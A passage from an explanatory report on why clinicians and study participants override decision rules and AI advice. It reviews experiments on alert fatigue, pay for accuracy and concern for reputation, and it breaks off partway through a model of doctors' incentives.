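Some of this inattention is a reasonable response to poor alerts. At the hospital where reviewers found only 7.3% of alerts clinically relevant, a prescriber would have had to read about 14 to find one that mattered. If each took 20 seconds, finding it would take more than four and a half minutes. A prescriber with a full waiting room may decide to spend that time on patients instead, and will then miss the useful alert too. This helps explain how prescribers can override up to 96% of medication alerts without disagreeing with most of them.

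Workload and repetition need different remedies, because a prescriber who dismisses alerts for lack of time should dismiss fewer on a quiet day, while one who has seen the same warning for the same patient at every renewal will probably dismiss it on any day. In either case, a larger reward for correct decisions might have little effect, because the prescriber is no longer reading the alerts closely enough to decide correctly.

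### Intensive-care clinicians and advice on sepsis

Counting overrides as yes-or-no events can also hide what clinicians do with advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four past patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For three of the patients, the clinicians saw an algorithm's advice on how much fluid to give and what dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. This was treatment advice rather than a risk score, and no one could be certain which treatment was right. The clinicians fell into four groups based on how they used the advice.

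| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without being influenced by the advice |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts of the advice and changed, delayed or rejected others |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed the advice completely or rejected it completely, depending on the patient |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

One clinician in the largest group accepted a vasopressor but wanted to try fluids first and wait a couple of hours. A record would show this as an override, although the clinician partly agreed. Clinicians chose the same combination of treatments as the algorithm in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice, compared with 33% when they had not seen it. Explanations of the advice made it seem more useful but did not increase agreement. The researchers deliberately picked patients for whom the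 algorithm's advice differed from usual practice, so agreement would probably be higher for ordinary patients.

Clinicians in this study never saw the algorithm proved wrong, but disagreeing with it could still reduce their trust. When the algorithm recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure did not seem low, one doctor said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI." Eight clinicians expected it to follow the standard guidelines, which call for fluids first. Someone who accepts advice only when it matches what they would have done anyway can't learn anything from it. But nobody had yet tested this algorithm on patients during treatment, and several clinicians said, reasonably, that they would want good evidence that it improved outcomes before trusting it.

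### The clinicians' own reasons

Clinicians most often justify overrides by pointing to facts missing from the record. Eleven of the 24 intensive-care clinicians said they would want to examine the patient, for example by raising the legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. One planned to do this whenever the algorithm disagreed, and to base the decision on the result. This is a good way to respond to a disagreement, because an examination produces the kind of information that can justify an override. But the clinicians in the experiment had only the recorded data, so they could not have based their overrides there on anything they saw at the bedside.

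Singh and colleagues, who work for a company that sells clinical AI, say that clinicians may override a score because they have information the software lacks, such as a patient's admission that they don't take a medication listed in the chart. They distinguish this from an override by a clinician who has the same information as the software but disagrees about what to do. They also describe clinicians who agree with a recommendation but have no time to act on it, who must follow a clinic protocol instead, or who lack the skill to carry it out. For example, a nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on a particular heart drug might not feel confident doing so and might refer the patient to a cardiologist instead.

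A patient's wishes can justify an override even when the score is correct. Suppose two patients each have a 2% risk of a heart attack. One hates hospitals and considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as a needless admission, so admission is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5%. The other is afraid of dying at home and considers a missed heart attack 99 times as bad, so admission is worthwhile if the risk is above 1%. The first should go home and the second should stay, but a recommendation based only on the score would be the same for both.

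A doctor may also doubt a score because its developers built it for another population. The almost fivefold gap between Dutch and American event rates for low HEART scores suggests that this concern is often fair. But if a score overstates everyone's risk, the remedy is to recalibrate it or change the threshold for the whole hospital, because overriding it for a few patients leaves the others with the wrong estimate. A single override is easier to justify when the patient belongs to a group that the validation studies left out.

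Finally, many clinicians feel that they owe each patient an individual judgment. One doctor in the sepsis study called it "fraught" to apply population estimates to a single patient, because patients differ so much. But a doctor's own estimate also comes from experience with other patients, usually far fewer than the score is based on. The duty is still a strong reason to examine the patient, check that the score's inputs are correct and ask what the patient wants.

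## Does paying people for accuracy make them override more?

Paying people for accurate predictions has made them override a formula more in some experiments and less in others. In the best-known experiment, from 1986, participants who could earn money abandoned a good formula more often and got fewer predictions right. In two experiments from the 2020s, people relied on a rule or an algorithm more when their pay depended on their results. None of the three involved medical decisions.

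### Predicting which students won honors

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, showed participants the grades of 20 students and asked them to predict which had won honors. Some participants, who were students themselves, also had a simple formula for turning the grades into a prediction. The formula was right 70% of the time. The researchers told them this and warned that it would be hard to beat.

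*The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999), a review of 74 experiments that varied participants' pay, describes one in which participants could use a formula to make judgments about 20 students. Unpaid participants mostly used the formula and got 66% right. Those who earned 10 cents a trial tended to abandon it and got 63% right. Applying the formula to all 20 students would have beaten both averages.

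The equation for the effect of overrides on accuracy, *q*(1 − 2*r*), gives a rough idea of how often people departed from the formula. If their departures had nothing to do with whether the formula was right, then *r*, the share of departures in which it was right, is 0.7. Accuracy therefore falls by 0.4 points for every point of *q*, so

*share of cases with a departure* = (70% − *accuracy*) / 0.4.

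This gives an override rate of 10% for the unpaid participants and 17.5% for the paid ones, or 2 and 3.5 students out of 20. These rates are inferred from the scores, not counted directly. They are probably too low, because people may have overridden the formula mostly when a student's grades were borderline, where it would have been right less often. If it was right in 60% of those cases, the rates would be 20% and 35%.

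Pay lowered accuracy in both the text and the table of Camerer and Hogarth's paper, but the figures differ, so the size of the effect is also uncertain. The table lists accuracy rates of 70%, 64% and 66%, apparently for participants who were unpaid, those paid by the trial, and those competing for one prize of about $7 in 1997 money. By the same calculation, the departure rates would be 0%, 15% and 10%.

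The participants had little money at stake. If the 10 cents was for each correct prediction, the paid participants earned about $1.26 and would have earned about $1.40 by always following the formula.

Arkes and colleagues also varied whether people learned the right answer after each prediction. *Education Increases Decision-rule Use* (Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues, 2022) cites the experiment as evidence that people use a rule less, and predict less accurately, when they get this feedback. The suggested reason, as Sieck and Arkes describe it, is that people switch strategies after a mistake without knowing that they may be abandoning the best one. They will usually see a mistake early, because a formula that is right 70% of the time has only a 17% chance of being right about all of the first five students.

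Other participants were told that the rule was more accurate than personal judgment, less accurate, or about equally accurate. Those told that it was more accurate used it more and predicted better. But according to Neumann and colleagues, pay lowered accuracy even in this group.

### Rating bonds with and without an aid

The same reward can make people more accurate when they have no formula and less accurate when they have one. In *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings* (Ashton, 1990), participants used three measures of a company's finances to predict which of four ratings its bonds had received. Some also had a decision aid, which gave a score for each bond, and some could win a prize, worth about $121 in 1997 dollars, which went to the top two of 51 people. The table shows the average number of correct ratings, as Camerer and Hogarth report them.

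| | No prize | Prize for the top two |
|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 4.64 | 5.58 |
| With the aid | 6.38 | 6.04 |

People with no prize to win made 1.74 more correct ratings with the aid than without it, while people competing for a prize made only 0.46 more. Those competing still benefited from the aid, but about three-quarters less.

Part of this could be sensible behavior in a contest. If all 51 people follow the aid exactly and the organizers break the tie by drawing lots, each person has about a 4% chance of a prize. If one of them instead changes a single rating, and the change has a 20% chance of being right, that person has a 20% chance of finishing first alone. The change lowers the expected number of correct answers but makes a prize about five times as likely.

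The spread of scores fits this explanation. When there was a prize, the variance rose from 1.85 to 3.35 among people with the aid, as it would if some of them were gambling, and fell from 3.57 to 1.74 among people without it. However, a contest can't explain why participants paid per trial did worse in the honors experiment, because they didn't have to beat anyone else to earn the 10 cents.

Neumann and colleagues cite a third experiment, by Samuels and Whitecotton in 2011, in which people with a decision aid also predicted less accurately when paid for accuracy. Professionals may also neglect such aids. Sieck and Arkes mention a later bond-rating study by Ashton in which only 2 of 91 auditors used the aid consistently.

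### When extra effort makes predictions worse

Camerer and Hogarth explain these results by comparing thinking to production in a factory. Effort is the labor, and knowledge, such as a rule of thumb, a memory trick or years of practice, is the capital. Pay can get people to try harder within an hour, but it can't give them knowledge that takes years to build. Whether the extra effort improves the result depends on the task.

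In a memory experiment by Libby and Lipe, participants studied a list of 28 checks that an auditor might look for in a company. Some earned 10 cents for each item they remembered, with a bonus for the five best performers, and they worked about three minutes longer than participants without these incentives. They recalled more items (12.0 compared with 9.8). When they only had to recognize the items on a new list, they did hardly any better (16.3 compared with 15.8). Extra effort helps people search their memory but adds little when they only need to recognize an item.

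Cash incentives can slow people down on some problems. Glucksberg gave people a puzzle that required an unusual use of an everyday object. When the materials came with a helpful visual clue, people competing for cash solved it in 3.7 minutes, compared with 5.0 for those who weren't. Without the clue, they took 11.1 minutes, compared with 7.4. They may have worked harder on obvious approaches that didn't lead to the answer.

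Predicting honors with a good formula is a task of this kind, because the best strategy is to leave the formula's predictions almost entirely alone. A person who thinks hard to earn the money will look for students the formula has misjudged. Without useful information, they will mostly replace correct predictions with wrong ones. Camerer and Hogarth see the same pattern in fields such as medicine and law, where experts often make a formula's predictions worse by adding their own judgment.

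This explanation is plausible, but Arkes and colleagues did not measure effort directly, so it is an interpretation of their results. Camerer and Hogarth also warned that many of the findings that pay hurt performance were open to dispute, and suggested that researchers first try to replicate them. Across the 74 experiments, pay most often did not change average performance.

Their review includes a task in which the best strategy is to do very little, and paying people moved them towards it. Participants bet repeatedly on which of two lights would come on. Suppose the red light comes on 60% of the time and the green one 40%, in random order. Always betting on red wins 60% of the time. Most people sometimes bet on green, and someone who does so 40% of the time wins only 52% of their bets (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). In a 1964 experiment by Siegel, Siegel and Andrews, people bet on the more frequent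 light 70% of the time without pay, 77% with pay and 93% with a stronger incentive.

Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people vary their bets because making the same bet hundreds of times is boring, and that they will put up with the boredom for money. The effect of pay may therefore depend on why people depart from the best strategy. Pay should reduce departures caused by boredom or carelessness, but it may increase those made by people who believe they can beat the rule.

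### Harsh penalties for error

How severely a task punishes mistakes matters too. Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991), in *Learning From Feedback*, studied this with a task in which participants saw one number and had to choose another. They then received points according to a formula that the researchers did not explain to them:

*points* = 500 − *a* × (*choice* − *correct value*)².

An error loses more points when *a* is larger. If someone's choice is 50 away from the correct value, they get 475 points when *a* is 0.01 but lose 750 points when *a* is 0.5. Someone who loses 750 points will probably conclude that they are doing something badly wrong, even though the choice is equally good in both cases.

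In the first of five experiments by Hogarth and colleagues, some participants could earn money if they averaged more than zero points over a series of trials. The researchers compared the groups on a common scale, 500 minus the average size of the error. According to Camerer and Hogarth's figures, participants who could earn money scored 70 points higher than the others when penalties were light and 18 points lower when penalties were heavy.

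Hogarth and colleagues had predicted this difference. A larger *a* teaches people more, because good and bad choices produce clearly different points. It also produces more discouraging results, and people respond to those by trying something else, even when their strategy was sound. Money strengthens both reactions. The researchers expressed this as

*performance* = *k*(*ba*^λ − *ca*),

where *k* is a constant, *b* is the strength of the learning effect, *c* is the strength of the urge to switch, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes the benefit of learning level off. If money raises *b* to *b*′ and *c* to *c*′, it improves performance only when

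(*b*′ − *b*) / (*c*′ − *c*) > *a*^(1−λ).

For instance, if λ is 0.5 and money raises *b* by 0.3 and *c* by 0.6, the left side is 0.5. Money then helps when the square root of *a* is below 0.5, so when *a* is below 0.25, and does harm when penalties are harsher than that.

These participants were learning a task and had no rule to override, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about overrides. The reasoning could still apply to a doctor who uses a risk score. Even a score that performs exactly as its validation predicted will miss a few patients, and if the hospital treats each miss as a serious failure, the doctor may stop using the score.

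### Two experiments in which pay increased reliance

Neumann and colleagues studied when pay does harm and found no harm. Their 171 participants, most of them Dutch university students, predicted the first-year grades of past applicants to a psychology program. For each applicant, they saw the average school grade, the admission test score, a short personal statement and the prediction of a decision rule that used only the school grades and the test. Participants made 20 predictions, then another 20 a month later, and saw the applicant's real grade after each one.

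Some participants could earn up to €5 in total for accurate predictions. Each prediction earned 12.5 euro cents if it was within half a point of the real grade on a ten-point scale, 7.5 cents if it was within 0.7 points, and 2.5 cents if it was within one point. About half of the participants also watched a ten-minute video on why rules predict better than people.

People who could earn money for accuracy made predictions slightly closer to the rule's than people who could not. The researchers had expected pay to push people away from the rule unless they had seen the video, but they found no evidence that the video changed the effect of pay.

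The finding is fragile because the effect was small and the *p*-value was 0.041, just under the usual limit of 0.05, in a study that tested several effects. Pay also had almost no relationship with accuracy. Its correlation with the size of people's errors was 0.00 in the first session and −0.05 in the second. Neumann and colleagues said they could not explain why pay had increased rule use and advised against reading much into it. Their experiment is weak evidence that small rewards increase rule use, but better evidence that they don't always reduce it.

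The second, much larger experiment, reported in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024), had almost 1,500 people estimate prices with advice from an algorithm. Some received fixed pay, others earned more if their own estimates were good, and others competed in a tournament. Both groups whose pay depended on results spent longer on the task and relied on the advice more than the fixed-pay group.

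This result doesn't fit the effort explanation well. Pay increased effort, as Camerer and Hogarth would expect, but people who tried harder leaned towards the advice, so effort alone evidently doesn't determine whether someone overrides. Perhaps people spent the extra time studying the advice or noticing how hard the task was.

The tournament result is also evidence against the idea that competition generally causes overrides. Competing gives people a reason to depart from the advice only if they expect their rivals to follow it closely. If most rivals ignore good advice, the best way to win is to follow it.

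Greiner and colleagues also varied how they described the algorithm. People used its advice more when the description said that it incorporated human expertise, and this effect was largest among those on fixed pay. People whose earnings depended on the result may already have had a reason to take the advice seriously, so the description influenced them less.

### Teaching people why rules work

In Neumann and colleagues' experiment, the video had a clearer effect than the money. It explained that rules make mistakes but still predict better than people do, and why adjusting a rule's predictions usually makes them worse. The table shows how far people's predictions were, on average, from the rule's prediction (smaller means they used the rule more) and from the real grade (smaller means they were more accurate).

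| | With the video | Without the video |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the rule, first session | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Distance from the rule, a month later | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Distance from the real grade, first session | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Distance from the real grade, a month later | 0.81 | 0.83 |

In the first session, the video brought people closer to the rule and made them more accurate. A month later, those who had seen it were still about as close to the rule, but those who had not seen it had also moved towards the rule, and the difference in accuracy had almost disappeared. The researchers found no sign within either session that people had learned from seeing the real grades, so it is unclear why the group that had not seen the video changed.

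All participants had read that the rule explained 25.3% of the variance in grades. That figure is correct, but it may sound unimpressive to someone who doesn't know that people's own predictions explain even less. In the first session, the predictions of people who got neither the video nor pay correlated at 0.31 with the real grades, which means they explained about 10% of the variance. The video may have worked because people learned from it what to compare the rule with.

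Education did not get people to follow the rule completely. Averaged over both sessions, people who got both the video and the pay made predictions whose correlation with real grades was about 0.10 lower than if they had copied the rule, compared with 0.19 lower for people who got neither.

People's reports of how much they had used the rule fit the researchers' original theory better than their behavior did. On a seven-point scale, average reported use was 4.12 for people with neither the video nor pay, 3.81 for those with only pay, 4.61 for those with only the video, and 5.19 for those with both. Pay seemed to lower reported use among people who hadn't seen the video and raise it among those who had, although neither difference was statistically significant by itself. The predictions showed no such pattern. People who were being paid and had just watched a video in favor of rules may have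 felt that they ought to say they had used one.

Telling people about a rule's accuracy can also make them more willing to use it. Neumann and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Eastwood and Luther in which people who read that a rule would be more accurate than personal judgment said they would be more willing to use such a rule in practice. But that study measured intentions, which may not match behavior, since people's reports in the grades experiment differed from their predictions.

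### Comparing the experiments

The table sets out the four experiments that combined pay with a rule or algorithm.

| Experiment | Prediction | Reward for accuracy | Result of paying people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkes and colleagues | Honors or no honors | 10 cents a trial, or one prize of about $7 | Used the formula less and were less accurate |
| Ashton | One of four bond ratings | About $121 for each of the top two of 51 people | Less accurate with the aid, more accurate without it |
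| Neumann and colleagues | First-year grade on a ten-point scale | Up to 12.5 euro cents a prediction | Stayed slightly closer to the rule, with no clear change in accuracy |
| Greiner and colleagues | A price | Pay for one's own results, or a tournament | Worked longer and relied on the advice more |

The size of the reward probably doesn't explain the conflict. In the honors experiment, participants paid per trial could earn at most $2, and another group competed for one prize of about $7. Participants in the grades experiment could earn at most €5, and Ashton's prizes came to less than $5 per competitor. Camerer and Hogarth found that introducing a small payment often changes behavior, but multiplying a modest one usually doesn't.

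Feedback doesn't explain it either. Neumann and colleagues showed everyone the real grades, expecting this to make people distrust the rule, but pay still did not make them use it less. Other evidence on feedback is mixed. Thiele and Jackson (2020), in *Does Feedback Increase Use of Decision Aids*, asked people to make 20 hiring decisions with an optional formula. Feedback on their own accuracy, the formula's or both did not significantly change how much they used it. Jackson, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Factors Influencing Use of a Decision*, found that people relied on a hiring aid more over repeated decisions when it was based on highly valid information.

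Arkes and colleagues and Neumann and colleagues both told people how accurate the rule was, so knowing its accuracy doesn't explain the difference either. However, "right 70% of the time" and "explains 25.3% of the variance" may leave very different impressions. A person who hears the first figure knows that the rule will be wrong about six students in 20, and may try to find them.

The type of answer may matter more. Someone who disagrees with a rule has to reject its answer on a yes-or-no question, but on a ten-point scale they can move a few tenths of a point and stay close to it. The grades experiment also paid people for near misses, which makes it a fairly lenient task, and Hogarth and colleagues found that money helps when penalties are light. These experiments don't test this explanation directly, because the type of answer, the payment scheme and the subject all changed together.

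It could also matter whether people form their own estimate before they see the algorithm's. Participants in the grades experiment saw the rule's prediction alongside the applicant's file, so they could follow it without giving up an estimate they had already made. A doctor who examines a patient before opening the score usually has an opinion already. If the doctor is paid for accuracy, they may think defending that opinion is the way to earn the money.

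Confidence may be a better explanation than any of these. Suppose a correct prediction earns a reward *B*. A person believes they would be right with probability *p* in a case where they disagree with the rule, and that the rule would be right with probability *s*. Working out their own answer costs them effort that they value at *e*. Overriding then seems worthwhile when

*B*(*p* − *s*) > *e*.

Suppose someone puts *p* at 80% and *s* at 70%, and values the effort of overriding at 2 cents. With a reward of 10 cents, they expect to gain only one extra cent by overriding, so they follow the rule. With a reward of 50 cents, they expect to gain five, so they override. Someone else puts *p* at 60% and *s* at 70%, but enjoys backing a hunch and values that enjoyment at half a cent after allowing for the effort. Without a reward, they override for fun. With a reward of 10 cents, they expect overriding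 to cost them a cent on average, so they stop. The higher reward makes the first person start overriding and the second person stop, and only the second becomes more accurate.

This model is oversimplified, but it would explain mixed results across groups with different levels of confidence. It also fits the baseball experiment described earlier, in which people who knew more about the sport were more confident and followed a good rule less. Bonner and Sprinkle (2002) note in their review that money's effects on effort vary widely and that it often fails to improve performance. Neumann and colleagues cite them in suggesting that personal characteristics such as confidence might determine what effect money has.

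The existing data test this idea only partly. If the video lowered people's confidence that they could beat the rule, pay should have brought those who watched it closer to the rule and pushed the others away. Their predictions did not show this pattern, but the researchers had planned the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. A better test would measure each person's confidence before mentioning money and then assign pay at random.

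Much of the disagreement may be due to chance. The drop of three percentage points in the honors experiment is only 0.6 of a student per participant, and the opposite effect in the grades experiment was barely statistically significant. Greiner and colleagues' experiment deserves more weight because it was larger, but it involved only one kind of task.

### Would clinicians respond in the same way?

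The 1986 result is hard to apply to clinicians, mainly because no participant could have beaten the formula. According to Neumann and colleagues, who cite correspondence with Arkes, the researchers had simulated the data so that any information outside the formula was random, so nothing else a participant noticed about a student could have helped. The grades experiment used real applicants, but their personal statements also added no useful information beyond their school grades and admission test.

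Clinicians often know something useful that a score leaves out, and that could reverse the effect of pay on accuracy. Suppose pay raises a group's override rate from 10% to 17.5%, as the scores in the honors experiment imply. If the rule is right in 70% of the overridden cases, accuracy falls from four points below the rule's to seven points below. If clinicians have good information and the rule is right in only 40% of those cases, the same increase in overrides raises accuracy from two points above the rule's to three and a half. An experiment in which the extra information is worthless can show that pay makes people override more, but not whether this would help or harm patients.

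The closest evidence on clinicians comes from the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Offering some of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The radiologists were practicing professionals with useful information of their own, so their response is more relevant than that of students predicting honors. But they were reading past X-rays, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

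Clinicians may well respond only weakly to being paid for accuracy. Camerer and Hogarth expect small changes in pay to do little for people who already care about doing well, and most doctors have stronger reasons than a bonus to avoid missing a heart attack. Pay also seems to increase the amount of work more than its quality. Camerer and Hogarth describe a review of 47 experiments, in which most of those that measured output found that pay raised it. Only six measured quality, and they found weak effects.

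Experienced clinicians might also be harder to persuade than students. In the grades experiment, older participants tended to depart further from the rule (a correlation of about 0.3). Some of this may be due to a chance difference between the groups, because those who watched the video were slightly younger on average. Neumann and colleagues suggest that experienced decision makers may trust their own judgment too much for a short video to change their decisions.

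Short experiments may understate what pay can achieve over several years. Laboratory participants have only the skills they bring, whereas a doctor paid for accurate predictions could take a course, ask colleagues for advice or track which overrides turned out well. Camerer and Hogarth estimate that one session of practice can improve performance as much as tripling the reward. If pay led clinicians to practice in these ways, it might eventually help even if it had no effect in the first month.

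A hospital trying this would also have to decide what to pay for. In the honors experiment, both kinds of mistake counted equally and every student had a known right answer. In a hospital, a bonus for that kind of accuracy would reward the wrong decisions. Among the admission policies compared earlier for patients with digestive bleeding, the most accurate would have earned the largest bonus despite missing 27% of the bad outcomes.

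## Does concern for reputation increase overrides?

Concern for reputation can make people override an algorithm more. In two experiments, online workers overrode an AI's advice more often, and were less accurate as a result, when they knew that someone would see how often they took it. Doctors may have a similar motive, because clinicians think less of colleagues who rely on AI. But concern for reputation can also reduce overrides. Shortly before an election, judges became more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants.

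### Workers whose evaluator could see them take advice

Economists use the term "image concerns" for worry about how others will judge one's ability, effort or confidence. The effect of this worry is hard to isolate because workers who come under closer observation often face other changes too, such as new targets. To isolate this effect, Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired workers and varied only what their evaluator could see.

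Almog hired 450 American freelancers through the job site Upwork in July 2025. Each worker earned $10 for sorting 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. For each image, the worker chose a category and then saw the AI's answer. If the AI disagreed, the worker could keep their own answer or switch. Almog told the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time, and that it might do well on images people found hard but miss some that looked easy.

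About 30% of the workers would receive an offer to repeat the job for $20, and their chances depended partly on a score from a human-resources specialist. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only the percentage of their final answers that were correct. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with AI advice.

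| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent on the first answer | 21.3 | 23.4 |
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer (all images) | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched to the AI's answer (when it differed) | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers overrode the AI in 36% of disagreements when their switching was hidden and in 44% when it was visible. Those in the visible group were 2.7 percentage points less accurate, although the specialist could see their accuracy too. The share of workers who were more accurate than the AI, which was right 85% of the time, was 24.7% in the hidden group and 18.5% in the visible group.

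Workers who override the AI more often can still be just as accurate if expecting to rely on themselves makes them study each image more carefully, or if they reject the AI's answer mainly when it is wrong. Workers whose switching was visible took about two seconds longer per image, but their first answers were not significantly better. To test whether they were more selective, Almog simulated cancelling 14% of the hidden group's switches at random. That group's average gain from the AI's advice fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4. The visible group gained 20.3 points, so its extra overrides were about as good as random ones.

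About half of the workers in the visible group also read that the specialist knew of their strong record on Upwork. Almog expected this to help, because a specialist who already thinks well of someone has less reason to draw conclusions from their use of AI. But switching fell by 4.6 points among the reassured workers and by 4.0 points among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some workers said the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

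The workers apparently feared looking unsure of themselves. After the task, they chose whether their public feedback should praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. Among those whose switching was hidden, 11.9% chose confidence. The share was 25.8% among the others, who first learned that the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more or less than average. Almog may have caused part of this difference by reminding them that heavy reliance on AI could worry future employers, but the reminder does not explain why more of them chose confidence instead of skill or effort.

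### How the workers judged each other

Almog later asked 93 of the returning workers to act as evaluators. They scored 20 other workers from 0 to 100 after seeing each one's accuracy and switching rate. Each evaluator was more likely to be paired with a worker they had scored highly, and would earn 25 cents for every correct answer their partner gave in the second job. The evaluators therefore had a financial reason to care only about future accuracy.

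The evaluators penalized switching anyway. On average, an extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by one point, and an extra percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36. A worker who was ten percentage points more accurate than another would therefore lose the whole advantage by switching 28 percentage points more often. Of the 70 evaluators whose scores clearly depended on switching, 69 marked it down. The second job also came with AI advice, so the penalty was not justified by a need for workers who could manage without it.

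With a simple model, Almog shows how such a penalty leads to overrides. Let *p* be the worker's confidence in their own answer and *κ* the chance that the AI is right. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches when *p* is below *κ*. If evaluators also penalize switching, the worker switches only when

*p* < *κ* − *λ*,

where *λ* is the penalty for one more switch divided by the reward for one more correct answer. With the evaluators' own weights, *λ* is 0.36, and the threshold falls from 85% to 49%. A worker who is 60% sure of an answer would then keep it, even though switching would raise the chance of being right to 85%.

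Almog considers the experiment a conservative test because the instructions said that only accuracy counted. But workers may have wondered why the specialist would see their switching rate if it didn't matter. Every switch was also a recorded change of mind, which may be more embarrassing than consulting an algorithm before giving any answer.

### An observer with no power over pay

The Upwork workers had a financial reason to impress the specialist. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that removed that reason. The 220 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, and did the same kind of task. They earned a $5 bonus if their final answer for one randomly chosen image was correct. Everyone then joined a video call of a minute or two to learn the result. Half knew in advance that the researcher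 on the call would also compare their use of the AI with the average.

Those who expected the comparison switched to the AI's answer on 39.5% of images, compared with 44.0% in the other group, and were less accurate (78.2% compared with 80.9%). Almog calculates that on the images where they gave up the AI's advice, their own answers were right only about a quarter of the time. More of them said they felt uncomfortable about the call (42 of 110, compared with 27 of 110).

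People evidently care what a stranger thinks of them even when the stranger can't reward or punish them. But this concern cost them only about 14 cents, the expected value of a 2.7-percentage-point drop in their chance of winning $5, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the same discomfort would affect a decision with serious consequences.

The comparison affected only participants who were not white. This exploratory finding came from a small sample, and Almog found no such difference in the larger Upwork experiment, so it may well be due to chance.

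### What clinicians think of colleagues who use AI

Doctors have some grounds to fear that using AI will make them look less skilled. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) surveyed 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, 178 of them physicians. Each clinician read one of three short accounts, chosen at random, of a physician recommending a new drug to a patient with diabetes. The physician used no AI in the first version, relied mainly on generative AI (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) to make the decision in the second, and used it only to verify a decision in the third.

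| Average rating | No AI | AI to verify | AI as main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the healthcare experience (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

The drop in rated skill from the first column to the last is very large, at about one and a half standard deviations. The clinicians rated generative AI as slightly useful for making accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7) and a version customized by their institution as more useful (4.96), so a belief that the software was useless does not explain the drop.

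These ratings may overstate the stigma attached to a validated risk score. When the survey took place in 2024, a clinician who had no objection to decision aids themselves could reasonably have doubted a colleague who let a general-purpose chatbot choose a drug. The participants were also volunteers from a single health system, equal to about 7% of the invitation mailing list. And the survey measured opinions of a fictional physician, so it can't show whether real physicians use AI less, or override it more, to protect their reputations.

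Doctors face a milder reputational penalty for using AI to verify their own opinion, but using it this way could lead to more overrides. Once a doctor has formed an opinion, following the software's advice may mean visibly changing their mind, as it did for Almog's workers.

### What patients think

Patients' opinions matter to doctors too, and researchers studied these opinions well before generative AI existed. *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007) reports four experiments. In the first two, students imagined having a possible ankle fracture or blood clot in a deep vein, then read about a doctor who used no computer aid, an unspecified one, or one from a prestigious medical center. The third experiment repeated the comparison with 74 patients in a clinic waiting room.

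The fourth experiment is the most relevant to overrides. In it, 131 third- and fourth-year medical students read about a doctor who used no aid, followed an aid's recommendation, or defied it by treating the patient either more or less aggressively. As in the other three experiments, participants thought the doctor without an aid had the greatest diagnostic ability.

A doctor who defied the aid looked less skilled than one who never used it. A doctor who wants to impress colleagues like these students would therefore do better to leave a score unopened than to open it and override it. In hospital records, this kind of concern for reputation would appear as missing scores rather than overrides.

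The reason people react this way is less clear. Shaffer suggested to American Medical News (2013) that the computer may seem to intrude on the relationship between doctor and patient. She added that people reading about an imaginary doctor see no white coat or medical degrees, so they may trust the doctor less than they would in real life.

A newer and larger survey found a much smaller penalty. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 American adults gave a doctor an average competence rating of 3.85 with no mention of AI and 3.66 when the doctor used AI for diagnosis, a drop of about 5%. Even using AI for administrative work lowered the rating, to 3.71. Willingness to make an appointment fell further, from 3.61 to 3.16 when the doctor used AI for diagnosis.

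British adults reacted quite differently when a study varied whether the doctor followed the aid. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023), in *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, asked 730 people to imagine seeing a doctor about stomach pain and constipation. In every version, the doctor consulted a computer program that recommended a test to rule out a serious disease. If the test was noninvasive, people were about 20 points more satisfied, on a 0–100 scale, with a doctor who followed the recommendation than with one who didn't. After they learned that the patient had the disease, the gap was about 31 points.

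Some of this effect may reflect a preference for tests, because the program always recommended doing more. The result still suggests that patients think less of a doctor who consults an aid in front of them and then rejects its advice to investigate. Patients may therefore discourage doctors from consulting a score, but also from overriding it downward once they have consulted it.

### Why a skilled doctor might skip a useful test

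In these surveys, people may be prejudiced against doctors who need help. *Conspicuous by Its Absence* (Dai and Singh, 2020) shows mathematically that a similar problem can arise even when colleagues draw correct conclusions from what they see. In the model, a doctor can diagnose a patient from a hunch or order a test that reveals the correct diagnosis. The test could be a laboratory test or an AI tool. Colleagues see whether the doctor orders the test, but not how accurate the doctor's hunches are. They prefer to refer patients to skilled doctors, so doctors have a reason to appear skilled.

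The doctor also cares about the patient. Dai and Singh write this as

*doctor's payoff* = *φU* + (1 − *φ*)*rβ*,

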